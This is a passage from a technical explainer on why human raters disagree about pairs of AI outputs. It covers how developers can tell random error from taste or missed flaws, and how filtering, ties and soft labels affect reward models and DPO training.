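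Having raters judge a pair again in the same order can make a habit look like a taste. Suppose half the raters always choose the output they see first and the other half always choose the second. If every rater sees A first, the votes split evenly and everyone repeats their choice, just as they would if the raters differed in taste. Reversing the order exposes the habit, because every rater then switches to the other output.

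To detect a weaker habit of favoring one position, the developer needs to repeat comparisons in both the original and the reversed order and check how often the rater chooses the same output. A rater with no opinion who picks the first output 80 percent of the time will choose the same output on 68 percent of repeats in the original order and 32 percent in the reversed order. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its choice after a reversal in at least 89 percent of comparisons of research ideas on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 80 percent. Separating the changes caused by order from ordinary variation would require repeats in the original order too.

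Rewording checks whether a choice depends on phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues added four control pairs to their test of reworded requests. The two requests in each pair were similar, but one was clearly more harmful. Without such a control, a rater who scored every request 50 would look perfectly consistent. The rater scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 control comparisons (8 percent).

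They recommend four checks: repeating the item, rewording it, changing the order, and asking several questions about the same value to see whether the answers fit together. They acknowledge that raters who read "helpful" in different ways can pass every check, because each applies their own interpretation consistently. To find these raters, a developer has to ask raters what they think the question means, or look for items on which two groups that usually rate alike differ.

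A larger change in wording can separate people's own preferences from their idea of a common standard. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to rate each item as other people would. Stable differences fell from 46.5 to 38.2 percent of the variance for paintings and from 25.7 to 19.2 percent for faces. If raters of AI outputs disagree about what they want but agree about what most users would want, taste is a likely cause. If they still disagree, the cause is unclear, because people can also differ in their guesses about what others prefer, as they evidently did about the paintings.

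### Asking for reasons

Raters' written reasons are most useful when they mention something someone else can check. If the people who chose B write that A's function would open files in the wrong folder, the developer can run the function to see whether the other raters missed a flaw. If they write that A is too long, there is nothing to verify, and a difference in taste becomes more likely.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) used annotators' explanations to separate errors from differences of opinion in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave 1,933 explanations, then judged whether their own explanations and one another's held up. Many items with several labels lost some of them when annotators rejected their own explanations, and more when they rejected other people's. The study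 concludes that apparent differences of opinion often include errors. An annotator's rejection of their own explanation is good evidence of an error. Rejection by the others is weaker evidence, because a majority that has missed something may reject the one correct explanation.

Annotators in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) could choose more than one label if they were unsure, but they chose only one in 83 percent of responses. According to the paper, this suggests that much of the variation lies between people and not in each person's uncertainty. But someone can be sure of one answer and, two weeks later, equally sure of another. On the same kind of task, workers in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues changed 27 percent of their labels.

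Raters' explanations can also show disagreement where their votes match. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13 percent of cases people gave the same label but understood the text differently. When the researchers used annotators' explanations to classify the causes of disagreement, the results agreed poorly with an earlier classification by linguists (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30). Part of the mismatch may arise because the categories are hard to apply, but it is still a reason to be cautious when researchers infer why raters disagreed by reading the outputs, as Zhang and colleagues did for their list of ten causes.

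Raters can also give a reason for a random choice. A person who picked A on impulse and then has to explain it will find something good about A. Asking again after a delay helps, because raters are less likely to repeat a reason they invented.

### Whether discussion finds the truth

Either new information or social pressure could explain why the researchers judging Reddit summaries agreed about 95 percent of the time after discussion.

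Suppose three random raters discuss the flaw pair, and anyone who noticed the defect can demonstrate it to the others. At least one of them will have noticed it in 78 percent of panels (1 − 0.6³). B wins in 80 percent, including the few panels that prefer it for its style alone. Now suppose instead that each panel always adopts its initial majority. Every panel still ends in complete agreement, but B wins only 50 percent of the time because each member is equally likely to start with A or B.

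Comparing the verdicts of separate panels shows whether facts or majorities decide the discussions. Two panels reach the same verdict 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if facts decide, but if majorities decide, they agree only 50 percent of the time, no more often than individuals did. The same comparison works on the taste pair, where panels that give in to the majority will each look unanimous, but half will choose A and half B.

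A developer can also see who changed their mind by having raters vote privately before the discussion and again some days later. Someone who learned of a real flaw should keep the new choice, while someone who gave in to end an argument may go back to the old one. A change is stronger evidence of a real flaw when the minority convinced the majority, since pressure usually works the other way. It still isn't proof, because a confident speaker can persuade people of something false. Having raters exchange written reasons without names or vote counts would remove some of the pressure while keeping the information.

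Discussion may also settle disagreements by changing the standard. If three raters decide that brevity should count for more than detail, they'll agree on the current pair and on many later ones because they have adopted a new rule. Another panel might have adopted the opposite rule.

### Adding time, evidence and known answers

A developer can test directly for missed flaws by giving raters more time or evidence and comparing their votes with those of a control group. The control group is needed because some raters will change their choice on any second reading. Half the raters should judge the pair again as before, and the other half should judge it again with more time, a tool or a note about a possible defect. The two groups should vote similarly on the coin-flip and taste pairs. On the flaw pair, the second group's votes should move toward B.

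The direction of the change matters more than its size. Extra time can also reduce random error, which widens the more popular output's lead. A shift toward the less popular output is harder to explain that way and suggests that most raters had overlooked something. If the votes don't change, either there was no flaw or the extra time and evidence weren't enough to expose it.

False notes about defects can sway raters. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a study in which raters reviewed errors that others had already marked in translations. The researchers added a few fake error marks. Most raters deleted them, but a minority kept around 80 percent of them. Starting from a good automatic system's marks still improved the ratings overall. A developer who tests raters by showing them notes should include some false ones. If false notes change as many votes as true ones,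 raters are deferring to the notes instead of checking them.

A developer can plant flaws in outputs to measure how often raters detect them. This rate is d in the detection model from the previous section, where most raters choose a flawed output with the better style (s = 5/6) whenever d is below 0.4. Measuring d precisely enough takes many examples. If raters catch 20 of 50 planted flaws, the true rate could be from 28 to 54 percent, so the developer doesn't know which output the majority would choose. The estimate also applies only to flaws like the planted ones.

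Two raters' lists of defects can give a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. Suppose one rater finds ten defects in a set of outputs, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second rater found four of the first rater's ten, or 40 percent. If that rater also found 40 percent of all the defects, there are 20 in total. The two raters found 14 of them, so both missed six. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will usually be too low, because both raters tend to find the easy defects and miss the hard ones.

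A gold label is a judgment from a more careful or better informed process, which the developer treats as correct. Gold labels on a small subset of pairs show whether raters' errors fall on both sides, as random errors do, or lean toward the flawed output, as missed flaws do. This test is necessary because raters can be consistent with themselves (stability) and with each other (reproducibility) without being right (accuracy). *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* sets out this distinction, which comes from Krippendorff.

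Where people differ in taste, a gold label only records the preference of whoever supplied it. If specialists wrote the gold labels for the two vaccine explanations, every newcomer who wanted the plainer one would seem to have made an error. Even unanimous labels can mislead. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation* describes a planned quality check using 12 items on which earlier annotators had all agreed, but the study's own annotators gave those items varied labels.

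### How many raters each pair needs

Most of these tests require several votes per pair. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines how to balance the number of items against the number of raters per item when comparing two AI models with a fixed total number of ratings.

The researchers built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. Each simulated item had its own probabilities for the possible answers. The human raters and model A drew their answers from those probabilities, while model B drew from a mixture of those probabilities and noise. In the main results, the mixture was 30 percent noise. The researchers checked how many ratings a statistical test needed to establish that A matched people better than B.

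The best number of raters per item depended on how they measured the match. One or two worked best in four of the five datasets when they compared only the most common answers. When they compared the share of raters who gave each answer, the best number ranged from 40 to 240, and 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough in every dataset. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten.

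Some of these results come from very few items, so they warrant some caution. The best result for chatbot safety used 500 ratings with 80 raters per item, enough for only six conversations. The best result for one set of job-related tweets used 250 ratings with 240 raters per item, enough for a single tweet. A test this small may separate two simulated models whose errors are alike on every item, but real models fail on some subjects and not others. The advice also changed with the statistical method. For the same measure of full vote shares, the narrowest confidence intervals came from eight or fewer raters per item. Pandita and colleagues note that they did not test their recommendations on newly collected data or try other kinds of noise.

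The simulator also treated every rating as independent, although in practice one person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real raters along with their answers. On one dataset of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to compare the most common answers rose from 500 to 2,500. On the chatbot data, some measures needed 100 raters per item instead of 40.

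*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once gave more stable rankings of AI systems than rating half as many documents twice. This is compatible with needing many raters on an item to estimate its vote split, because a ranking of systems needs only an average over many items. The study compared only one and two ratings per document, so it provides little evidence about ten.

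None of these studies was about the causes of disagreement. If each rater votes only once on a pair, the coin-flip, taste and flaw pairs look the same in the data, whether 10 people vote or 500. A developer with a budget of 1,000 votes for 50 close pairs could collect votes from 20 different raters on each pair, which would give each split a standard error of about 11 percentage points. For the same money, the developer could have 10 raters judge each pair twice. The standard error of each split would rise to as much as 16 points, but the developer would have 500 repeated judgments and could estimate raters' average consistency to within a few points.

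### Reading the tests together

The table shows the expected result of each test on an evenly split pair when the disagreement has only one cause. Real disagreements often have more than one cause.

| Test | Random error | Taste difference | Missed flaw | Where the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pair after a delay | About 50% make the same choice | Nearly all make the same choice | Anywhere from 50% to 100% make the same choice | Memory inflates consistency, and stable skill looks like taste |
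| Swap the order | Choices vary, and may follow position | Choices stay with the same output | About as much change as on a plain repeat | Without a plain repeat, order effects and random error look alike |
| Reword the question | Choices vary | Choices stay the same if the meaning does | About as much change as on a plain repeat | Raters who read the question differently but consistently pass |
| Ask for reasons | Reasons are vague or change later | Reasons are stable and cite different qualities | Some raters name a defect that others don't mention | People invent reasons for random choices |
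| Let raters discuss | Panels agree internally but split from one another | Disagreement remains, or one side gives way | Separate panels converge on the sound output | Social pressure also produces agreement |
| Add time or evidence | Little change if the outputs are equal, otherwise a clearer lead for the better one | Little change | Votes move toward the sound output | Raters may trust false evidence, or the evidence may not expose the flaw |
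| Plant flaws | Raters catch most of them, apart from lapses | Raters catch most of them | Raters miss many of them | Natural flaws may be harder or easier to see |
| Compare with gold labels | Errors fall on both sides | "Errors" depend on whose taste set the label | Errors lean toward the flawed output | The gold label may miss the same flaw |

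## Removing close pairs, weighting them down or recording ties

If raters disagree about a close pair because of random error, their votes carry little information about which output is better. A developer may then delete the pair, combine several votes into one label, give the pair less weight or record a tie.

Random errors cancel out with enough votes, so they need not distort a reward model. But developers often buy only one vote per pair, and a large reward model can memorize individual mistakes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, saw signs of such memorization in the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at about 4,500 training steps and then fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fitting noise.

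### Deleting pairs

Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference, a filter that needs only one vote per pair. Suppose a rater expresses that preference whenever two outputs seem to differ by less than one standard deviation of the random error in a comparison. The filter would keep 84 percent of pairs that really differ by two standard deviations, but also 32 percent of pairs that are exactly equal.

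Other developers have trained on clear preferences too. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta discarded pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3, and that Qwen2's developers had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses.

With several votes per pair, a developer can keep only the pairs on which all raters agree. This filter still keeps some pairs on which raters choose at random. If three raters each toss a coin, all three will choose A one time in eight and B one time in eight, so a quarter of such pairs will be unanimous.

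| True score gap | Unanimous with 3 raters | Unanimous with 5 raters | Unanimous panels of 3 that chose the better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6% | neither is better |
| 0.5 | 29% | 10% | 82% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 95% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 99.8% |

If half the pairs in a dataset are coin flips and half have a gap of 2, coin flips will make up 27 percent of the pairs on which a panel of three agrees unanimously. Keeping only these pairs also exaggerates the preferences that remain. If a share q of raters prefers A, the odds that a unanimous panel of three chose A are (q / (1 − q))³. The reward model learns the logarithm of these odds, so its gap is three times as large as the full vote implies.

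In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters compare the two responses in each HelpSteer2 pair, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three closest votes and rounded their average to a whole number. They then dropped 10 percent of pairs because even those three votes were more than two points apart, and another 22 percent because the average rounded to 0. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

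Much of that rise is automatic, because the rule deletes the votes that disagree. The rule also gets worse at removing random preferences as the number of raters grows. Suppose each rater chooses at random between "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better". With three raters, the rule keeps 25 percent of such pairs. With four, it keeps 62.5 percent, because it drops the odd vote from a 3 to 1 split and keeps the three that match. With five, at least three votes must match, so the rule keeps every pair and treats the preference as unanimous.

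### Majorities and reliable raters

Taking the majority keeps every pair, and under random error it picks the better output more often than a single vote does. But the label doesn't show how close the vote was, since 3 to 2 and 5 to 0 produce the same one. With three votes per pair, a log-odds gap of 1 between two outputs in the individual votes becomes a gap of about 1.5 in the majority labels. The outputs stay in the same order, so a developer who needs only a ranking loses little.

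A refinement is to give reliable raters more influence. If rater j picks the better output with probability a_j and raters make independent errors, the best rule adds up a weight for each vote:

weight_j = log(a_j / (1 − a_j))

A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4, so the first outweighs five raters like the second. But a_j is hard to measure without gold labels, and a developer has to estimate it from how often the rater agrees with others or from the rater's consistency. With a small panel, even a simple consistency filter can change many verdicts; it reversed 18.6 percent of them in Ghafouri and colleagues' simulations.

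### Smaller weights and softer labels

A developer who doesn't want to delete close pairs can give them less weight in training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the usual training penalty by the strength of the preference, so that a pair rated "much better" counted three times as much as one rated "slightly better". Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models favor the right response, rose modestly, from 91.5 to 92.7 percent. The researchers had already removed the pairs that raters disagreed about most.

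Label smoothing changes the label instead of the weight. The developer assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and uses the penalty

−(1 − ε) · log P(chosen over rejected) − ε · log P(rejected over chosen)

With ε = 0.1, the reward model minimizes its loss by predicting a 90 percent chance that the chosen output is preferred, even when every rater picked it, which limits the score gap to 2.2. A fixed ε applies equally to obvious and close pairs, although random error affects close pairs far more.

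To set the correction for each pair, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Bai and colleagues' data and averaged the pair's score gap, which is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. In another pair, whose average gap was almost exactly zero, someone had asked for help with a running routine, and both replies asked what kind of running or program the person wanted.

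They then sorted the pairs by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Reward models trained on the lowest 20 percent did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next 20 percent, where gaps were near zero, were about 50 percent accurate. Reversing the labels on the lowest 20 percent made them about as useful as normal data. These were probably not close pairs, because reversing a label chosen at random only replaces it with another random label. Random error can also make a rater choose the clearly worse output, and these are the mistakes that a reward model can be used to find and reverse.

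When GPT-4 compared language models trained with and without label reversal, those trained with it won 66 to 10 on harmful prompts, with the rest tied. On prompts that asked for help, each side won 20 comparisons.

How well automatic cleaning works depends on the model that does it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to clean preference data. When an older reward model reversed labels, people agreed with only 57 percent of the reversals. When two stronger reward models decided together, people agreed with 92 percent of the reversals and 86 percent of the decisions to keep a label.

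Comparing a small sample of the rejected pairs with human judgments can show whether a filter is worth having. *PADMÉ* (2026) applied two filters to 150 machine-made pairs that people had also judged. Together, the filters raised the share of labels matching the human majority from 73.3 to 84.6 percent. The first filter worked, since only 14 of the 36 pairs it rejected had matching labels. The second rejected ten pairs, eight of which had matching labels, and raised the share by less than half a point.

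### What a reward model learns from a tie

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive a very small difference, and added a threshold t that the perceived difference must exceed before the judge picks a winner. With Δ as the score of A minus the score of B,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − Δ))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(t + Δ))

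P(tie) = (e^(2t) − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins)

If t is 0, ties never happen and the model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues set t to log 3, or about 1.1, so that two equally good outputs tie half the time.

| Score gap | A wins | Tie | B wins | Penalty if the rater declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 48% | 17% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 1.40 |
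| 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 2.17 |

The last column shows how a tie differs from a deleted pair. When a pair is recorded as a tie, the loss grows with the gap between the two outputs' scores, so training pulls the gap toward zero whichever output scores higher. If the pair is deleted, nothing penalizes a large gap, and the reward model can score one of two equal outputs much higher than the other.

Chen and colleagues observed both effects with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores each output by how much more probable it has become since training began, and applies the logistic penalty to the difference between the two outputs' scores. The researchers had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed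 a clear pair, and the two with the closest quality scores formed a tied pair.

When the model was trained only on clear pairs, its score gaps on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 at one training setting. It usually gave one of two nearly equal translations a close to 100 percent chance of winning. Training on both kinds of pair with Rao and Kupper's formula reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. The model then correctly identified 72 percent of ties, up from 33 percent, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87 to 75 percent.

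Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if one translation had won made the translations worse. Adding them with the tie formula matched the quality of training on clear pairs alone and kept the model closer to its starting version. In the same comparison on Reddit summaries, the researchers had to identify ties from the gaps between a trained model's own scores. No person declared a tie in either task, so the results show how the formula handles ties but not whether raters use a tie option well.

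Forcing raters to choose can make a Bradley-Terry reward model underestimate every gap between outputs. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved this in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assuming that raters follow Rao and Kupper's model and toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. At the threshold in the table, the reward model would learn a true gap of 2 as 1.6 and shrink the smallest gaps by a quarter. This distorts only the measured strength of the preferences, since the ranking doesn't change. The proof depends on the coin toss. If raters who can't decide tend to pick the longer answer instead, forcing them to choose will also favor length. Liu and colleagues tested their approach with ties labelled by language models, because few human datasets include ties.

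Raters may use a tie option to avoid careful reading, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left it out. They found an overall preference in 45.5 percent of pairs whose responses had equal individual helpfulness scores, and they take this as a sign that comparing responses reveals finer distinctions. But by the arithmetic above, their rule would produce a preference in 25 to 100 percent of pairs even if raters chose at random, depending on the number of raters.

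### Four training sets with different levels of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether low-agreement pairs are worth training on. They started from the 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had published, kept the pairs with more than one rater, and built four sets of 2,000 pairs. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement and another the pairs with the lowest. For both, they preferred pairs that many raters had judged. The third set followed the spread of agreement in the original data, and the fourth was a random sample.

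They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the low-agreement set learned slowest and was the least accurate by a clear margin. The model trained on the mixture learned fastest and was the most accurate.

They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, a type of text that none of the models had trained on. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 means the scores put the summaries in the same order as the experts' ratings, and 0 means there is no relation between the two orders.

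| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Finally, they used each reward model to train a small language model to write summaries, and counted how many words and phrases those summaries shared with human-written ones. The mixture did best and the low-agreement set did worst. The reward model trained on the high-agreement set had good accuracy, but using it produced no improvement on two of the three measures. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that reward models learn superficial signs of quality from pairs everyone agrees on, because one summary is so obviously worse.

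The low-agreement set failed in every test, so that result is convincing. The mixture's advantage over the high-agreement set is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture and the random sample had similar spreads of agreement, yet their correlations for factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69. If two similar sets can differ that much, the gap between 0.54 and 0.35 for coherence could also be due to which pairs happened to be in each set. High-agreement pairs were best for factual consistency, perhaps because the choice is easy when raters notice an invented fact.

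### Later filtering experiments

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly used DPO and UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of responses scored by AI raters. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. One version of the win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs into three groups by the difference between the two responses' scores, then trained a model separately on 5,000 pairs from each group. Performance fell steadily as the difference shrank. This confirms that close pairs make poor training data on their own, at least for ordinary preference training.

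It is less clear whether to remove close pairs from a larger dataset. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the data, measured how badly each one predicted the labels in the other half, and dropped the half of all pairs with the worst predictions. The length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1 to 27.1 percent for one model and from 18.2 to 24.9 percent for another. When Pang and colleagues repeated the method with a newer judge, the length-corrected rate fell slightly for both models, from 9.4 to 8.9 percent and from 5.1 to 3.9 percent, while the uncorrected rate rose, sharply in one case. Some of the original benefit may therefore have come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method tends to produce.

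They argue that the dropped pairs were too difficult for the model, not mislabelled. As evidence, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40 percent and found no improvement. This rules out labels that are mostly wrong but not random labels, which would stay random when reversed. The effect of model size is better evidence for their claim. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 percent for one with 14 billion, which suggests that some hard pairs contain information that only a larger model can use.

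Pang and colleagues found another use for the closest pairs. After training with DPO on the clear pairs, they trained the model to imitate the chosen response in each of the 7,387 closest ones. This gave a higher length-corrected win rate than deleting those pairs. One reason may be that DPO penalizes only the difference between two responses, so it can make both less probable when the texts are similar, while imitation can't. The gain doesn't show that the votes were informative, because imitating the rejected response might have worked as well when both were good. When the researchers applied the approach to the closest half of the data, the win rate dropped below that of the starting model.

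Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps according to an already trained model, and beat the full dataset in seven of eight DPO comparisons. They argue that, among pairs where a model already favors the chosen response, the penalty changes the model most when the gap is near zero. But the change is even larger when the model favors the rejected response, and if the label is random, the direction of the change is random too.

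The pairs Qi and colleagues selected may not be close. They ranked gaps by signed value, not distance from zero, so a gap of −5 counted as smaller than a gap of 0. If the trained model scored the rejected response higher in more than 10 percent of pairs, every selected pair was one of these. A random 10 percent of the data also beat the full dataset in four of the eight comparisons, so part of the gain came from training on less data. For reward models, the selected pairs gave a higher overall score than the full dataset on only one of four datasets.

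These results support Gooding and Mansoor's finding about using only low-agreement data. They don't confirm that a mixture beats clear pairs, because whether it did depended on the training method, the definition of a hard pair and the correction for length. Also, except in one of Qi and colleagues' datasets, machines labelled or selected the pairs, so human lapses of attention didn't affect the results.

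### Cleaning when the cause is taste

Suppose 73 percent of raters have a stable preference for A and 27 percent for B. A panel of three will be unanimous for A 39 percent of the time and for B 2 percent. If only unanimous verdicts are kept, the minority's share of the labels falls from 27 to 5 percent. Using the majority vote of a large panel reduces it to zero. Training a reward model on these labels then treats a substantial group's preference as a mistake.

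Reliability weights can even reverse the votes of a rater from the minority. If similar pairs make up much of the dataset, that rater will agree with most others less than half the time. An estimated accuracy below one half gives a negative weight, so the formula would count the rater's vote for B as evidence for A.

Deleting pairs that split evenly favors neither group directly, but it removes the only data on how to weigh one taste against the other. With the two vaccine explanations, the remaining pairs would show that readers like both depth and plainness, but the reward model could still score depth far above plainness. Converting the even split to a tie keeps the gap at zero, which is right for the average rater, but it records indifference where every rater had a firm opinion.

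If raters can record a tie, those who see no difference between two outputs will do so, while those with strong opposing tastes will still pick a side. Researchers could then tell apart a pair with many ties and a pair with many votes on both sides, even though both have an average near zero.

### Cleaning when raters have missed a flaw

Filters do the most damage when a few raters have seen something that the others missed. For example, if one rater in ten notices a flaw but the flawed output still wins 75 percent of the votes because of its style, a filter that requires all three raters on a panel to agree keeps 44 percent of the pairs, nearly all with the wrong winner. A majority vote of three chooses the flawed output 84 percent of the time, up from 75 percent for a single vote.

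Weighting by agreement also penalizes raters who notice the flaw. On these pairs, they agree with another rater 25 percent of the time, while raters who miss the flaw agree 67 percent of the time. Automatic label reversal could have the same effect, because a reward model trained on the votes scores the flawed output higher, so a correct vote against it looks like an error. Smoothing does less harm, but the flawed output still scores higher. With ε = 0.1, its lead shrinks from 1.1 to about 0.85.

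When some raters miss a flaw in one output, a tie option can help if the two outputs are otherwise equally appealing. Raters who miss the flaw may then declare a tie, which leaves the choice between the outputs to those who noticed it. A tie option won't help if the flawed output has the better style, because raters who miss the flaw will have a reason to choose it.

The rule in *HelpSteer2-Preference* can easily discard a rater's warning. If three raters call A slightly better and a fourth calls B much better, the rule drops the fourth vote and records a preference for A. But Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also asked raters for written reasons, so a developer could read why the fourth rater disagreed before deleting the vote.

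## Training on the full split of votes

A majority label discards the minority's votes. A developer who thinks that raters differ in taste has a reason to keep those votes, and can do so by training on the share of votes each output received.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of raters who chose an output, such as 0.73, instead of only which output won. Label smoothing also avoids treating the winner as certainly better, but it adjusts every pair by the same amount, while a soft label depends on how raters voted on that pair.

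Write q for the share of raters who chose A, and P for the reward model's predicted chance that a rater will choose A. The penalty for the pair is

−q · log P − (1 − q) · log(1 − P)

As the gap between A's score and B's increases, the penalty changes at the rate P − q. Training widens the gap when P is below q, narrows it when P is above q, and settles when P equals q, which happens at the gap of log(q / (1 − q)) given earlier. If most raters prefer A, a majority label sets q to 1. P stays below 1 at any finite gap, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

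Small panels make soft labels unreliable. If four raters each have an 88 percent chance of choosing A, they will usually all choose it, making the soft label 1 instead of 0.88. These errors average out over many similar pairs, but a large model can memorize them first. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared training on individual votes with training on their average, using images that people had sorted into categories. Both methods aim at the same result, but individual votes worked better when each image had only a few votes. With the full set of votes, the two methods did equally well.

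Most of the evidence for soft labels comes from classification. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on images, politeness ratings and judgments about whether one statement follows from another. Training on soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on the last task and left it about the same on the other two. It also brought predictions closer to the human vote shares on all three. The paper reports an average improvement of 32 percent, but its detailed results show error falling by 32, 13 and 16 percent, an average of about 20.

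Results on preference pairs are mixed. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained small reward models on several datasets with split votes. On RewardBench, soft labels scored 79.4 percent against 77.7 percent for majority labels after training on one dataset, but 71.7 percent against 75.9 percent after training on MultiPref. Majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate. The choice of labels also affected reinforcement learning, where language models trained against the majority-label reward model soon began to score worse on a separate, stronger reward model.

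### What a single score leaves out

An even split gives a gap of zero whether the raters were indifferent or sharply divided. For example, suppose we add a third answer, C, to the two vaccine explanations, and it gets 5 for depth and 5 for plainness.

| Answer | Specialists' score | Newcomers' score | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (deep) | 8.5 | 4 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| B (plain) | 4 | 8.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
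| C (balanced) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 |

Raters split evenly between any two of these answers, so a Bradley-Terry reward model gives all three the same score. But a newcomer is much better off receiving B than C, and much better off receiving C than A.

As the coin-flip and taste pairs showed, more votes of the same kind won't reveal why raters disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly which populations could produce a given split when raters are anonymous, must choose, and toss a coin if they have no preference. A 70 to 30 split, for example, could come from a population in which 40 percent firmly prefer A and 60 percent have no preference.

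Saravanan and colleagues combine repeated judgments, which measure stable disagreement, with an option to abstain, and use the results in a rule for developers. If many raters have no preference, developers should ask for more information or hold off. If few lack a preference but stable disagreement is high, they should personalise. Otherwise they should treat the disagreement as noise. The researchers tested the rule only on simulated data built to match their assumptions.

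### Scores with a spread

To represent divided opinion, a reward model can predict two numbers for each output, a mean score and a spread, instead of a single score. If the scores different people would give an output follow a bell curve with that mean and spread, Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero gives the vote split. Thurstone's σ described one observer's fluctuating impressions, but here the spread also covers differences between people.

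An even split between A and B doesn't reveal either spread, because the formula gives 50 percent whenever the means are equal. The reward model has to learn the spreads from votes that compare A and B with other outputs. Suppose A and B both have a mean of 6, but A's spread is 3 and B's is 0.3. Against a third output with a mean of 5 and a spread of 0.3, B wins 99 percent of the votes and A only 63 percent. The vote on a divisive output like A is closer to even whether the other output is weaker or stronger.

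The calculation assumes a bell curve and treats the two scores as independent. Without some such assumption, anonymous votes are not enough to estimate how much score gaps vary between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of statistical methods can't do this reliably unless the developer knows something about who cast each vote.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced this approach to language models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches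 the chatbot to mention the grant less, although the minority who need it lose far more than the majority gain.

They proved that ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by the average share of votes each would win against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They also proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank outputs correctly by average benefit. A developer can use a predicted spread to spot an output that divides people, but the spread can't guarantee that the means are right.

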